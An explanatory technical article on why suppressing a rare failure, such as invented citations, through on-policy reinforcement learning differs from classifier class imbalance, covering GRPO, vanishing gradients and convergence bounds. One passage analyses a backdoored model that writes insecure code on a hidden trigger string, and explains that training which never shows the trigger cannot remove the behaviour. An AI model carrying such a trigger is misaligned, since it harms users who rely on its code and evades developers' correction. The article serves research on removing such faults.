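# Why suppressing a rare behaviour in a generative model is not a class-imbalance problem, and what still carries over

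## Class imbalance, on-policy training and the comparison between them

Class imbalance means that one class in a training set has far fewer examples than another. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, usually learns the rare class badly from such data. The problem arises in detecting fraud, machine faults and medical anomalies. Researchers have worked on it since the 1990s. They have explained much of why this happens, and a few of their remedies are now standard.

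A generative model such as a chat assistant may answer nearly every question acceptably but occasionally cite an article that does not exist. Developers often try to stop this by training the model on its own answers. They sample a large number, mark the bad ones, and adjust the model to make those less likely. Almost every sampled answer is fine, so the examples that matter are scarce, and the task resembles fraud detection. If it is the same problem, the remedies for class imbalance should work on it with little change.

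### A classifier with one rare class

Suppose a bank wants to detect fraudulent payments, and 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The class frequency $m$, the fixed fraction of training examples that belong to the rare class, is then 0.001. A program that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, reject the plain error rate for data of this kind on just these grounds. They use the balanced error instead, which is the average of the error rates of the classes, each class counting equally whatever its size. For two classes:

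$$\text{balanced error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fraud}) + P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{honest})\,\big]$$

The program that never flags anything has a balanced error of (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. Among 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, a classifier that catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments makes 10 + 999 = 1,009 mistakes. Its accuracy is about 99.0%, lower than the 99.9% of the program that never flags anything, but its balanced error is only (10% + 1%)/2 = 5.5%. The classifier with the lowest possible balanced error also stays the same when $m$ changes, as long as frauds and honest payments each look the way they did before.

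Rarity harms the training itself in two ways, which are easy to run together. With only a few frauds to learn from, a model may pick up accidental features of those few and miss the next one. That is a shortage of information. The other trouble is that the common class dominates the updates. Training lowers the average loss over all examples (the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, is an average too:

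$$\nabla L = (1-m)\,\nabla L_{\text{honest}} + m\,\nabla L_{\text{fraud}}$$

With $m = 0.001$, honest payments have 999 times the weight of frauds in every step.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, measured how much this dominance slows learning of the rare class. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 50 of the 5,000 pictures in one class and all 45,000 in the others, so that the rare class made up about 1 example in 900. ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, got almost none of the rare class right for the first 60 or so passes through the data. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, it needed nearly three times as many passes again (292%) to reach 90% on the rare class. For other networks this figure ranged from 145% to 450%, and it was mostly lower for the larger ones. These results are averages of three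 runs and use accuracy on the training pictures, so they show how slowly the networks learn the rare class but not how well they generalise.

The size of the delay depends on more than how rare the minority class is. In two of the researchers' other data sets, the minority made up about 3% of the examples, but training took 45% longer for satellite images and 416% longer for census records. The same researchers also trained a network on the majority alone until it converged, then switched to the full data. The parameters had to move by only about 0.6% of their overall size, but this took 469 passes on average. A model that ignores the minority can have parameters very close to those of one that does not, in a region where the gradients are tiny.

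### The standard remedies

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare cases by a larger factor than the loss on common ones. In reinforcement learning, the term can also mean multiplying the reward for rare cases. The classic factor is the inverse of the class frequency. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud counts 1,000 times and each honest payment about once, so the two classes have equal total weight.

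Resampling changes how often rare cases appear in the training batches. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) divides it into oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare class, and undersampling, which leaves out examples of the common one. To fill half of each batch with frauds, the bank would have to show each fraud 999 times as often as each honest payment.

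Focal loss puts less weight on easy examples. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for image detectors, where there were so many easy examples that they dominated the ordinary loss. It multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p_t)^\gamma$, where $p_t$ is the model's current probability for the correct class and $\gamma$ is a setting the engineer chooses. With $\gamma = 2$, an example whose correct class has a probability of 99% keeps one ten-thousandth of its loss, while one at 50% keeps a quarter. The factor depends on an example's difficulty, not its class, so an honest payment that is hard to classify also keeps its weight.

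Logit adjustment shifts the scores by the log of the class frequency. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives to a class before it turns its scores into probabilities, and the adjusted rule picks the class with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$ for input $x$, $\pi_y$ is the frequency of that class, and $\tau$ is a setting, often 1. In the bank's case the score for fraud rises by $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ and the score for honest hardly moves. This amounts to flagging every payment whose estimated chance of fraud is above 0.1%, where the unadjusted rule waits for 50%. Menon and colleagues show that, with accurate probabilities, no other rule has a lower balanced error. They also give a version that builds the shift into the training loss. (A generator is another matter: raise the score of a rare output there, and the model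 writes it more often.)

### On-policy training

In reinforcement learning terms, a generative model is a policy, which here means a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes output $y$ when given prompt $x$. On-policy training uses outputs sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The model therefore generates new training data each round, whereas the bank's payments existed before anyone trained a classifier on them.

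The running example is an assistant that supports its answers with references. In 1 of 1,000 answers it invents a source, citing a nonexistent article with believable authors and a believable journal. A failure is an output that shows the behaviour to be suppressed, here an answer with an invented source. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that the policy produces a failure on a given prompt, here 0.001. The failure cannot occur on some prompts, such as arithmetic sums, because they don't call for a reference. The prompt share $d$ is the fraction of training prompts on which the failure can occur, and the overall rate of failures is $d$ times $p$. If one prompt in ten called for sources, the overall rate would be 1 in 10,000. Unless stated otherwise, every prompt in the example calls for sources ($d = 1$) and has the same failure rate.

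A round of training goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a prompt and has the current policy write a group of $G$ answers to it. Eight is a common number.
2. A grader labels each answer as acceptable or as a failure. The grader may be a person, a program that looks up references in a catalogue, or another model. An acceptable answer gets reward 1 and a failure gets reward 0.
3. The trainer subtracts the average reward of the group from the reward of each answer. The difference is the advantage of that answer.
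4. The trainer changes the parameters so that the log-probability of each answer goes up or down in proportion to its advantage. The next round samples from the changed policy.

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A missed failure is a failure that the grader accepts, such as an invented article that closely resembles a real one. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the grader labels a failure, such as a real article missing from the catalogue.

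The mathematics behind step 4 is short. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which for one prompt equals $1-p$ if the grader makes no mistakes. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, the basis of most methods of this family. Here $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline that the trainer subtracts from it, in this case the group average. The formula rests on the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. With it, the derivative of a sum over every possible answer, which nobody could compute, becomes an average that a few samples can estimate. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected gradient as it was, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero under the policy, and it cuts the noise. (The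 group average does depend slightly on each answer in it; the only effect on the expectation is a factor of $(G-1)/G$.)

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *CoRPO* (2025) writes the gradient as a sum over tokens in the same way. The same advantage multiplies every term, so when an answer is penalised for an invented source in its last line, the update also lowers the probability of the good paragraphs above it.

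*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version that much current work uses, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It differs from the recipe above mainly in one division:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Below, "group standardisation" means dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) still includes this step in its formula for the advantage. Suppose one of the eight answers in a group invents a source. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each acceptable answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. Without the division, these would be +0.125 and −0.875.

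Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the same quantity for very large groups. If $p$ is the failure rate, an acceptable answer gets $+\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At $p = 0.001$, these values are +0.03 and −31.6.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, stress this property: a group that is all correct or all wrong yields no learning signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that nobody divides zero by zero.)

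GRPO has two brakes. One is clipping, which limits how much the trainer can gain by changing the probability of a token within a round; it matters because trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and by the later steps the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The other is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price:

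$$\text{objective} = \text{expected advantage} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Trainers can also draw training samples from a proposal distribution instead of from the policy. This is a second distribution built to produce failures more often than the policy does. For example, prompting the assistant in a way that encourages it to make up references would create a proposal distribution.

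### The comparison at its strongest

A set of 1,000 payments might contain one fraud, and a set of 1,000 graded answers might contain one invented source. In each set, the other 999 items are much alike and the model already handles them well, but they still fill most of the training batches.

The numbers look worse when answers are sampled in groups. A trainer who samples 8,000 answers in 1,000 groups of eight can expect eight invented sources, nearly always in eight different groups. The other 992 groups contain only acceptable answers, so under GRPO their advantages are all zero and their 7,936 answers contribute nothing to removing the fault. Even in a group that contains a failure, seven of the eight terms in the gradient come from acceptable answers. Frequent outputs could plausibly dominate the update. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that in models training on mathematics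 problems, high-probability responses dominate the group gradient simply because they occur repeatedly.

There is a formal link as well. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, rewrote the GRPO objective for rewards of 0 and 1, leaving aside the KL penalty, and found a familiar object inside it. For each prompt the objective is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \big(\text{average score of acceptable outputs} - \text{average score of failures}\big)$$

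where the score of an output grows with the probability that the policy gives to its tokens. Training that pushes up the scores of one class and pushes down those of the other is an old approach to classification. It goes back to work on the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The factor in front is the weight of the prompt, and it is the same whether $p$ stands for the rate of failures or of successes. It is 0.5 for a prompt on which the model fails half the time and 0.032 for one on which it fails once in 1,000, about a sixteenth as much. So the prompt with the rare failure has little influence on the total, much as the fraud has little influence on the bank's average loss.

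Li and colleagues make the comparison explicitly. On hard problems a model's wrong answers far outnumber its right ones, which they call "a classic data imbalance issue". In their example, there is one correct answer and 100 wrong ones. If one wrong answer scores above the correct one and the other 99 score below it, the AUC is 0.99 but the model still ranks a wrong answer first, which is the same problem as with the 99.9% accurate fraud detector. Their remedy, taken from the imbalance literature, concentrates on the wrong answers with the highest scores. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their full method averaged 53.3% accuracy, against 45.7% with GRPO. The full method also drops clipping and the weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so not all of that gain is due to the treatment of imbalance, though the method did better on average with that treatment than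 without it.

Plyusov and colleagues adapted focal loss by multiplying the advantages of a group by $(1 - \text{success rate})^\gamma$, so that groups in which most answers are correct count for less. With eight answers per prompt, the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. In both these cases the rare class is the correct answer and training is meant to make it common, whereas training against invented sources is meant to make an already rare behaviour rarer.

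Other borrowings address different kinds of imbalance. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025), which is unrelated to its near-namesake, deals with training sets in which one subject area supplies most of the prompts, an imbalance in $d$ rather than $p$. PACS, introduced by Li, Chen and colleagues in *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025), goes furthest in treating the policy as a classifier. It takes the prompt and answer together as the input and the reward as the label, and trains the policy to predict that label with the ordinary classification loss. Where correct answers outnumber incorrect ones, or the reverse, it gives the two classes different weights. This scheme would apply to rare failures as well as rare successes.

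People have built working methods on this comparison, so it is more than a loose analogy. But applying results from the bank's classifier to the assistant means assuming that the two cases are alike in four respects.

- The frequency premise: the rare case has a fixed frequency. Frauds make up 0.1% of the bank's training set on the first day of training and on the last, and the comparison treats the assistant's failure rate as the same sort of number.
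- The single-label premise: the rare class is one label. "Fraud" is one of two verdicts open to the classifier, with one score that an engineer can weight or shift, and the comparison treats "invents a source" as one such item.
- The label premise: labels are given and true. Each payment comes with a correct record of whether it was a fraud, and the comparison treats the grader's verdicts as equally dependable.
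- The recognition premise: the aim is to recognise the rare class. The bank's classifier does its job when it answers "fraud" to a fraud, and the comparison treats the training of the assistant as a task of that kind.

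## How a policy's own failure rate differs from a fixed class frequency

The frequency premise leaves out the effect of training on the data. Unlike the share of frauds among the bank's payments, the assistant's failure rate falls as its training succeeds, so the next round of training data contains fewer failures. Two small models show this difference exactly. Each has one adjustable number, a logit, so we can derive its whole learning curve with a little calculus.

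### Two learning curves

Take the classifier first. Let $e$ be its error on the rare class, meaning the probability that it gives to the wrong label when a payment is a fraud. Suppose that one logit $z$ governs the verdict on every fraud, with $e = 1/(1+\exp(z))$. The ordinary classification loss on a fraud is $-\ln(1-e)$. Frauds make up a fraction $m$ of the examples, so they contribute $-m\ln(1-e)$ to the average loss, and the slope of this with respect to $z$ is $-me$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore raises $z$ at the rate $\eta m e$. A small rise in $z$ lowers $e$ by $e(1-e)$ times as much, which gives

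$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta\, m\, e^2 (1-e)$$

One factor of $e$ comes from the loss, whose gradient shrinks as the classifier gets frauds right. The other comes from the curve that turns logits into probabilities, which is nearly flat where the probability is close to 0 or 1.

For the policy, let $z$ be the logit of producing a failure, so that $p = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$. With rewards of 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a failure, the expected reward over all prompts is $1 - dp$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $-dp(1-p)$. Gradient ascent lowers $z$ at the rate $\eta d p(1-p)$. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$ once more to get from the logit to the probability gives

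$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, d\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

When $e$ and $p$ are small, the factors in brackets are close to 1 and the two equations have the same form. The failure rate $p$ corresponds to the classifier's error $e$, and the prompt share $d$ corresponds to the class frequency $m$. (This matching is derived here and does not come from the papers discussed below.) An assistant with $d = 1$ and $p = 0.001$ therefore corresponds to a classifier that trains only on the class in question and already gives the right label a probability of 99.9%, so the assistant's fault is rare because it has nearly finished learning. The usual comparison pairs $p$ with $m$ rather than with $e$, because both are 1 in 1,000.

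The policy equation has an exact solution:

$$\eta\, d\, t = g(p_t) - g(p_0), \qquad g(p) = \frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For small $p$ the term $1/p$ outweighs the others, so the reciprocal of the failure rate grows at a steady pace. With $d = 1$, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 1% takes $\eta t$ of about 108. Going from 1% to 0.01% takes about 9,900, and from 0.01% to 0.0001% about 990,000. Each hundredfold cut takes about a hundred times as much training as the one before.

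As its error falls, the classifier slows down in the same way, and imbalance slows it further. At $m = 0.001$, cutting its error on frauds from 1% to 0.01% takes $\eta t$ of about 9.9 million instead of 9,900. That factor of 1,000 is the same at every stage because $m$ is fixed.

### Rare prompts and rare samples

The overall failure rate is $d$ times $p$, so it can be low because $d$ is low or because $p$ is. Imagine two assistants that each invent a source in 1 of 1,000 answers. The first is equally likely to do so on every prompt, so $d = 1$ and $p = 0.001$. The second invents sources only on questions about obscure legal history, which make up 0.2% of prompts, and it fails on those half the time, so $d = 0.002$ and $p = 0.5$.

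If the trainer changes nothing, both faults decline at much the same pace. The overall rate is $q = dp$. Multiplying the policy equation by $d$ gives $dq/dt = -\eta q^2(1-p)^2$, in which $d$ no longer appears on its own. Cutting $q$ tenfold takes $\eta t$ of about 9,000 for the evenly spread fault and about 12,400 for the legal-history fault. A trainer who watches only the overall rate could hardly tell which of the two assistants was in training.

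The trainer can resample prompts, however, when the fault is confined to a rare kind. Prompts come from outside the policy, so the trainer can collect more questions about legal history until they fill half of every batch. The tenfold cut then takes $\eta t$ of about 50 instead of 12,400. This is much like the bank's resampling, and it works for the same reason, since the policy's success doesn't affect how many such questions the trainer includes. For the evenly spread fault there are no prompts to add, since $d$ is already 1. Failures that occur only on rare prompts are therefore close to ordinary class imbalance, unlike failures that are rare on every prompt, because training itself makes the latter rarer.

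Extra prompts help only up to a point. Once the assistant fails on 5% of legal-history questions, cutting that rate another hundredfold takes $\eta t$ of about 4,000, even if those questions make up half of each batch. By then, failures are rare mostly because $p$, the failure rate on those questions, is low.

A hidden trigger is the extreme case of a rare prompt. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain string, and the string appears in 1 of 10,000 training prompts. The model fails 90% of the time when the string is present, so the behaviour is rare only because the string is rare. Reducing that failure rate to 1% takes $\eta t$ of about 1.2 million. If the trainer finds out what the string is and puts it into half of the prompts, the required $\eta t$ falls to about 240.

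If the string never turns up in training, $d$ is zero and so is $dp/dt$, and no amount of training helps. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, for policies with separate parameters for every situation. When training leaves out a situation, the gradient for it is zero whatever the policy does there, so training can settle on a policy that is optimal everywhere else and wrong in that situation. A neural network shares its parameters between prompts, so training on ordinary prompts may change the triggered behaviour a little, but nothing in the gradient steers that change in the right direction.

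The running example, with $d = 1$ and the same $p$ on every prompt, is the evenly spread fault by construction. Real assistants probably lie somewhere between the two. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. It reports that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, and uses this growth to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times the query volume tested. The largest probability would not grow if every query had the same one, so a good part of the rarity of the behaviours studied comes from how few prompts are likely to produce them.

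A trainer can check whether invented sources are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on certain ones by taking a prompt that has produced one and sampling 100 more answers to it. The expected number of further inventions is 0.1 for the evenly spread fault and 50 for the legal-history fault. A single pass over 1,000 prompts with one answer each wouldn't distinguish the two, because it would show about one invention either way.

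### Groups that contain no failure

The equations above describe the average update. An actual update depends on which answers the trainer happens to draw, and most draws contain no failure at all. The chance that a group of $G$ independent answers contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $G = 16$, about 1.6% of groups contain at least one unacceptable answer. The other 98.4% contain only acceptable answers, and their advantages are all zero.

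| Failure rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.80% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

As the failure rate falls, lower rows of the table apply. A group would need 693 answers to have an even chance of containing a failure at $p = 0.001$, and about 6,900 at $p = 0.0001$.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the opposite case, hard problems that the policy has not yet solved. In a similar example from *ANCORA* (2026), 1 output in 256 is valid and each group has eight outputs, so only about 3% of groups contain a valid output and the other 97% or so give no gradient.

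At a given moment, a rare success and a rare failure provide equally little training signal, but the signal grows as a policy learns the success and shrinks as it unlearns the failure. If training on the few useful groups raises the share of valid outputs from 1 in 256 to 1 in 16, about 40% of groups contain a valid output, and learning speeds up. In the one-logit model, the success rate $s = 1 - p$ follows $ds/dt = \eta d s^2(1-s)^2$, so it changes fastest at $s = 1/2$ and slows as $s$ approaches 1, where a policy has almost unlearned a failure. This is a reason for caution when applying to rare failures the methods that Li and colleagues and Plyusov and colleagues tested on rare correct answers.

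*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) studies problems a model has nearly mastered, where most samples are redundant correct solutions and failures become "exceedingly sparse". It attributes the difficulty of training on these problems to poor access to informative failures, which still exist. *Save Your Saturated Data* compared changes to the data, the sampled answers, the rewards and the advantages on such problems. Adding constructed wrong answers to the groups of sampled answers helped most, while changing only the reward statistics was less reliable. This fits the arithmetic, because a group without a failure has no reward differences for rescaling to amplify.

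Larger groups might seem an obvious answer. But 16,000 answers at $p = 0.001$ contain about 16 failures whether the trainer arranges them in groups of 16 or of 64. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tried larger groups on five kinds of task, among them graph colouring and Python programming. They went from 16 to 24 answers per prompt and kept the number of updates the same, so they paid for 50% more samples. The share of updates with both right and wrong answers rose only from 16.1% to 18.5%, and in Python from 2.0% to 2.3%. If every prompt had had the same small chance of an odd answer out, the average would have risen to about 23%. The shortfall suggests that on many prompts the chance was practically nil. (Their uniform groups include ones where every answer was wrong, so this is only indirect evidence about rare failures.)

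### How fast the failure rate can fall

The one-logit model predicts that $p$ falls roughly as $1/(\eta d t)$. This agrees with what theorists have proved about a more general case, a softmax policy that chooses among any finite number of actions and has one logit for each. Softmax is the function that turns a set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In their 2020 paper, Mei and colleagues show that such a policy, trained with exact gradients, approaches the best expected reward at a rate proportional to $1/t$. They also show that it cannot do better. For rewards of 0 and 1 with two actions, their lower bound comes to

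$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{6t}$$

once $t$ is large enough, for any learning rate up to 1. A failure rate of one in a million therefore takes at least about 167,000 steps, even if every step uses the exact gradient and no sampling noise gets in the way.

The constant in front of $1/t$ depends, sometimes drastically, on where training starts. The same researchers ran a policy with three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When it started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the optimum within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. An assistant that already gives 99.9% acceptable answers is at little risk of getting stuck this way, but it improves slowly because it is on the long tail of the curve.

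Trainers sometimes add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, which avoids the $1/t$ limit. The paper proves that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but the policy it converges to still fails at a fixed rate. With two actions and a bonus of strength $\tau$, that rate is $1/(1+\exp(1/\tau))$, or about 1 in 22,000 for $\tau = 0.1$. A weaker bonus lowers this failure rate but also weakens the guarantee of fast convergence.

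Language model trainers cannot compute exact gradients. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove the same $1/t$ rate when each update uses a single sampled action and the learning rate stays constant. Earlier proofs needed a shrinking learning rate to control the noise. The noise shrinks by itself, because a policy that nearly always does the same thing also produces nearly the same update each time. They also show that no action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to $1/t$. The chances of drawing the action at each step therefore add up to infinity, so the policy keeps sampling it forever, at longer and longer intervals. For the assistant, this means that training will always have more invented sources to learn from, but will never remove them completely.

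These proofs assume a separate logit for every action, which a neural network does not have. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei et al., 2025) lets the actions share a smaller set of parameters through fixed features. The $1/t$ rate survives if some linear function of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. Without that condition, it can fail. In one of the paper's examples, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy has two parameters. From some starting points, gradient ascent converges to the action with reward 8, even without sampling noise. Something similar may happen if an invented reference has much the same features as a real but obscure one, in which case the one-logit curve is too optimistic.

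Language models brought their own version of the problem to light in 2023 and 2024. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt is small. The average reward does not matter. Their bound has the form

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

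where $V$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The outputs themselves may vary a great deal. An assistant can phrase its answer in a million ways, but if 999 in 1,000 of them earn the same reward, $\sigma$ is only about 0.03. The bound is a loose one for this case. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.001$ the factor $\sigma^{2/3}$ drops from 0.63 to 0.10, while the gradient in the one-logit model drops from 0.25 to 0.001.

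A study of seven text-generation data sets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small models by present standards, found that three of the data sets had many prompts on which the model was stuck at a low reward. On two of those three, the spread of a prompt's rewards before training correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward, at 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised training, which imitates given target answers, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. Supervised training gets its targets from outside the policy, so its gradient need not vanish when the policy's own outputs all receive the same reward. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with hardly any gradient still contributes little to the update compared with the others.

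In their study of mode collapse, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a sharper result about a single rare output. They divide a policy's outputs into modes, each a distinct way of answering, and give every mode its own logit. If a mode has probability $\pi_b$ and no advantage exceeds $B$ in size, then the expected size of the update to its logit is at most

$$2B\,\pi_b\,(1-\pi_b)$$

The chance that it appears in a group at all is at most $G\pi_b$. For $\pi_b = 0.001$ and $B = 1$ the bound on the update is about 0.002. Their concern was with correct solutions that a model loses in training, since a mode that has become rare gets almost no signal that could bring it back. The proof makes no use of the mode's being correct, however, so it applies equally to an invented source. (Group standardisation raises $B$, which is a matter for reweighting.)

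Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, describes the mechanism in a LessWrong post using a toy softmax policy. The update to each logit is the action's advantage times the probability of sampling it. For a rare failure, the advantage is large and negative, but the probability is tiny. Geodesic also compared exact updates with sampled ones, and found that runs from the same starting point ended in quite different places depending on what the policy sampled early on. Large batches with small steps reduced the spread. Geodesic warns that toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way, and this applies to the one-logit model too.

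### The classifier's gradient fades as well

A defender of the comparison with class imbalance can fairly object that fading does not distinguish the policy from the classifier. The classifier's equation also contains the square of a shrinking number, its gradient shrinks as its error on frauds falls, and its curve has the same $1/t$ tail.

The reply is correct about the average, and the two curves do have the same shape. But the speed of learning is the product of how often a rare case comes up and how much the model learns from it, and a different factor shrinks in each case. Frauds come up in the training data at the constant frequency $m$, and each one moves the classifier's logit by $\eta e$, which shrinks as the classifier improves. Each failure that the policy samples moves its logit by about $\eta(1-p)^2$, which is close to the full step $\eta$ when $p$ is small, but the policy samples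 failures less often as $p$ falls.

These figures come from the one-logit models, with a learning rate of 0.1, a class frequency of 0.001 and one update for each answer or payment. The frauds include repeats.

| Fall in $p$ or $e$ | Answers sampled | Failures among them | Payments shown | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 9,000 | 23 | 9 million | 9,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 90,000 | 23 | 90 million | 90,000 |
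| 0.01% to 0.001% | 900,000 | 23 | 900 million | 900,000 |

The policy needs only 23 failures for each tenfold reduction in its failure rate, and most of the work is in sampling and grading answers to find them. The classifier has to be shown frauds more and more times, but the bank can reuse the ones it already has. With 100 frauds on file, it can show each one 90 times to get the first 9,000. The same frauds return in every pass through the data, so the bank can measure the classifier's error on them at any time. It can also show them more often, which reduces the number of payments it has to process. A larger learning rate would shorten training for both models, but the policy's outcome would then depend on a handful of samples.

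A trainer can make a policy's data behave more like the bank's by storing outputs and reusing them. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and trained on all the stored examples equally, alongside the usual fresh samples. The update for a stored solution then no longer vanishes as its probability goes to zero. Averaged over five kinds of task, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 44.4% without the store and 74.8% with it. Training 50% longer without the store gave 43.4%. The experiment shows that reusing examples can make a large difference, but the store was meant to preserve correct solutions, so the result does not settle whether reusing old failures would work as well for suppressing a behaviour.

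Whether a fading signal is a problem when the harm fades along with it depends on the purpose of the training.

### Minority classes under gradient descent

In a neural network, the classes share parameters and can pull them in opposite directions. The one-logit classifier leaves this out because its logit for frauds is separate. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2023) studies this competition. At the beginning of training, the majority's gradient is so much larger that a step can increase the loss on the minority. In an experiment with 60 majority examples for every minority example, the network classified the whole majority class correctly within the first epoch, while its accuracy on the minority stayed at zero for a time.

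They give the exact condition for avoiding this. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the gradients of the two classes and $C$ the length of the majority's gradient divided by that of the minority's. A small step lowers the minority's loss only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$$

Early in training, $C$ is proportional to the imbalance. If $C$ is 60, the angle between the two classes' gradients has to be below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict is enough to set the minority class back. When the gradients are equally long, the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

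That suggests normalising the gradient per class. The trainer computes each class's gradient separately, divides it by its own length, and adds the two results. Francazi and colleagues prove that with small enough steps the loss then falls for both classes, and in the 60-to-1 experiment the initial setback disappeared. This holds when every step uses the full data set. With small batches, the minority's gradient rests on very few examples, so its direction is noisy, and normalising its length doesn't reduce that noise. Larger batches or oversampling help because they bring more minority examples into each step.

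Bachoc and colleagues prove a related result about the geometry of the loss. Under strong imbalance, each solution for the full data lies within $4\tau/\delta$ of a solution that ignores the minority. Here $\tau$ bounds the slope and curvature of the minority's part of the loss, and $\delta$ is the least curvature of the majority's part near its solutions. Since the minority's part is an average over all the data, its size scales with the class frequency. The class frequency, which is fixed before training begins, therefore affects how close the two solutions are guaranteed to be.

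Per-class normalisation transfers to a policy only in part. A trainer could treat failures and acceptable answers as two classes and give their gradients equal length, but only if the batch contains a failure. At a failure rate of $p = 0.001$, a batch of 512 answers contains none 60% of the time, so the failure gradient is zero and has no direction to normalise. At $p = 0.0001$ this happens 95% of the time. The bank can get the exact gradient for frauds by enlarging its batches until they cover the whole data set, but the assistant has no finite set of outputs to cover. The method is more promising for failures on rare prompts, because the trainer can include such prompts in every batch and normalise by prompt type.

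### Data that respond to the model

Class frequencies can change in practice. One such change is label shift, in which the classes occur with different frequencies in training and in use, but each class looks the same as before. For example, fraud might rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of payments before Christmas, and the bank can correct for this by using the new frequency in its logit adjustment. The cause of label shift lies outside the classifier, so the concept doesn't fit a failure rate that falls because training has worked.

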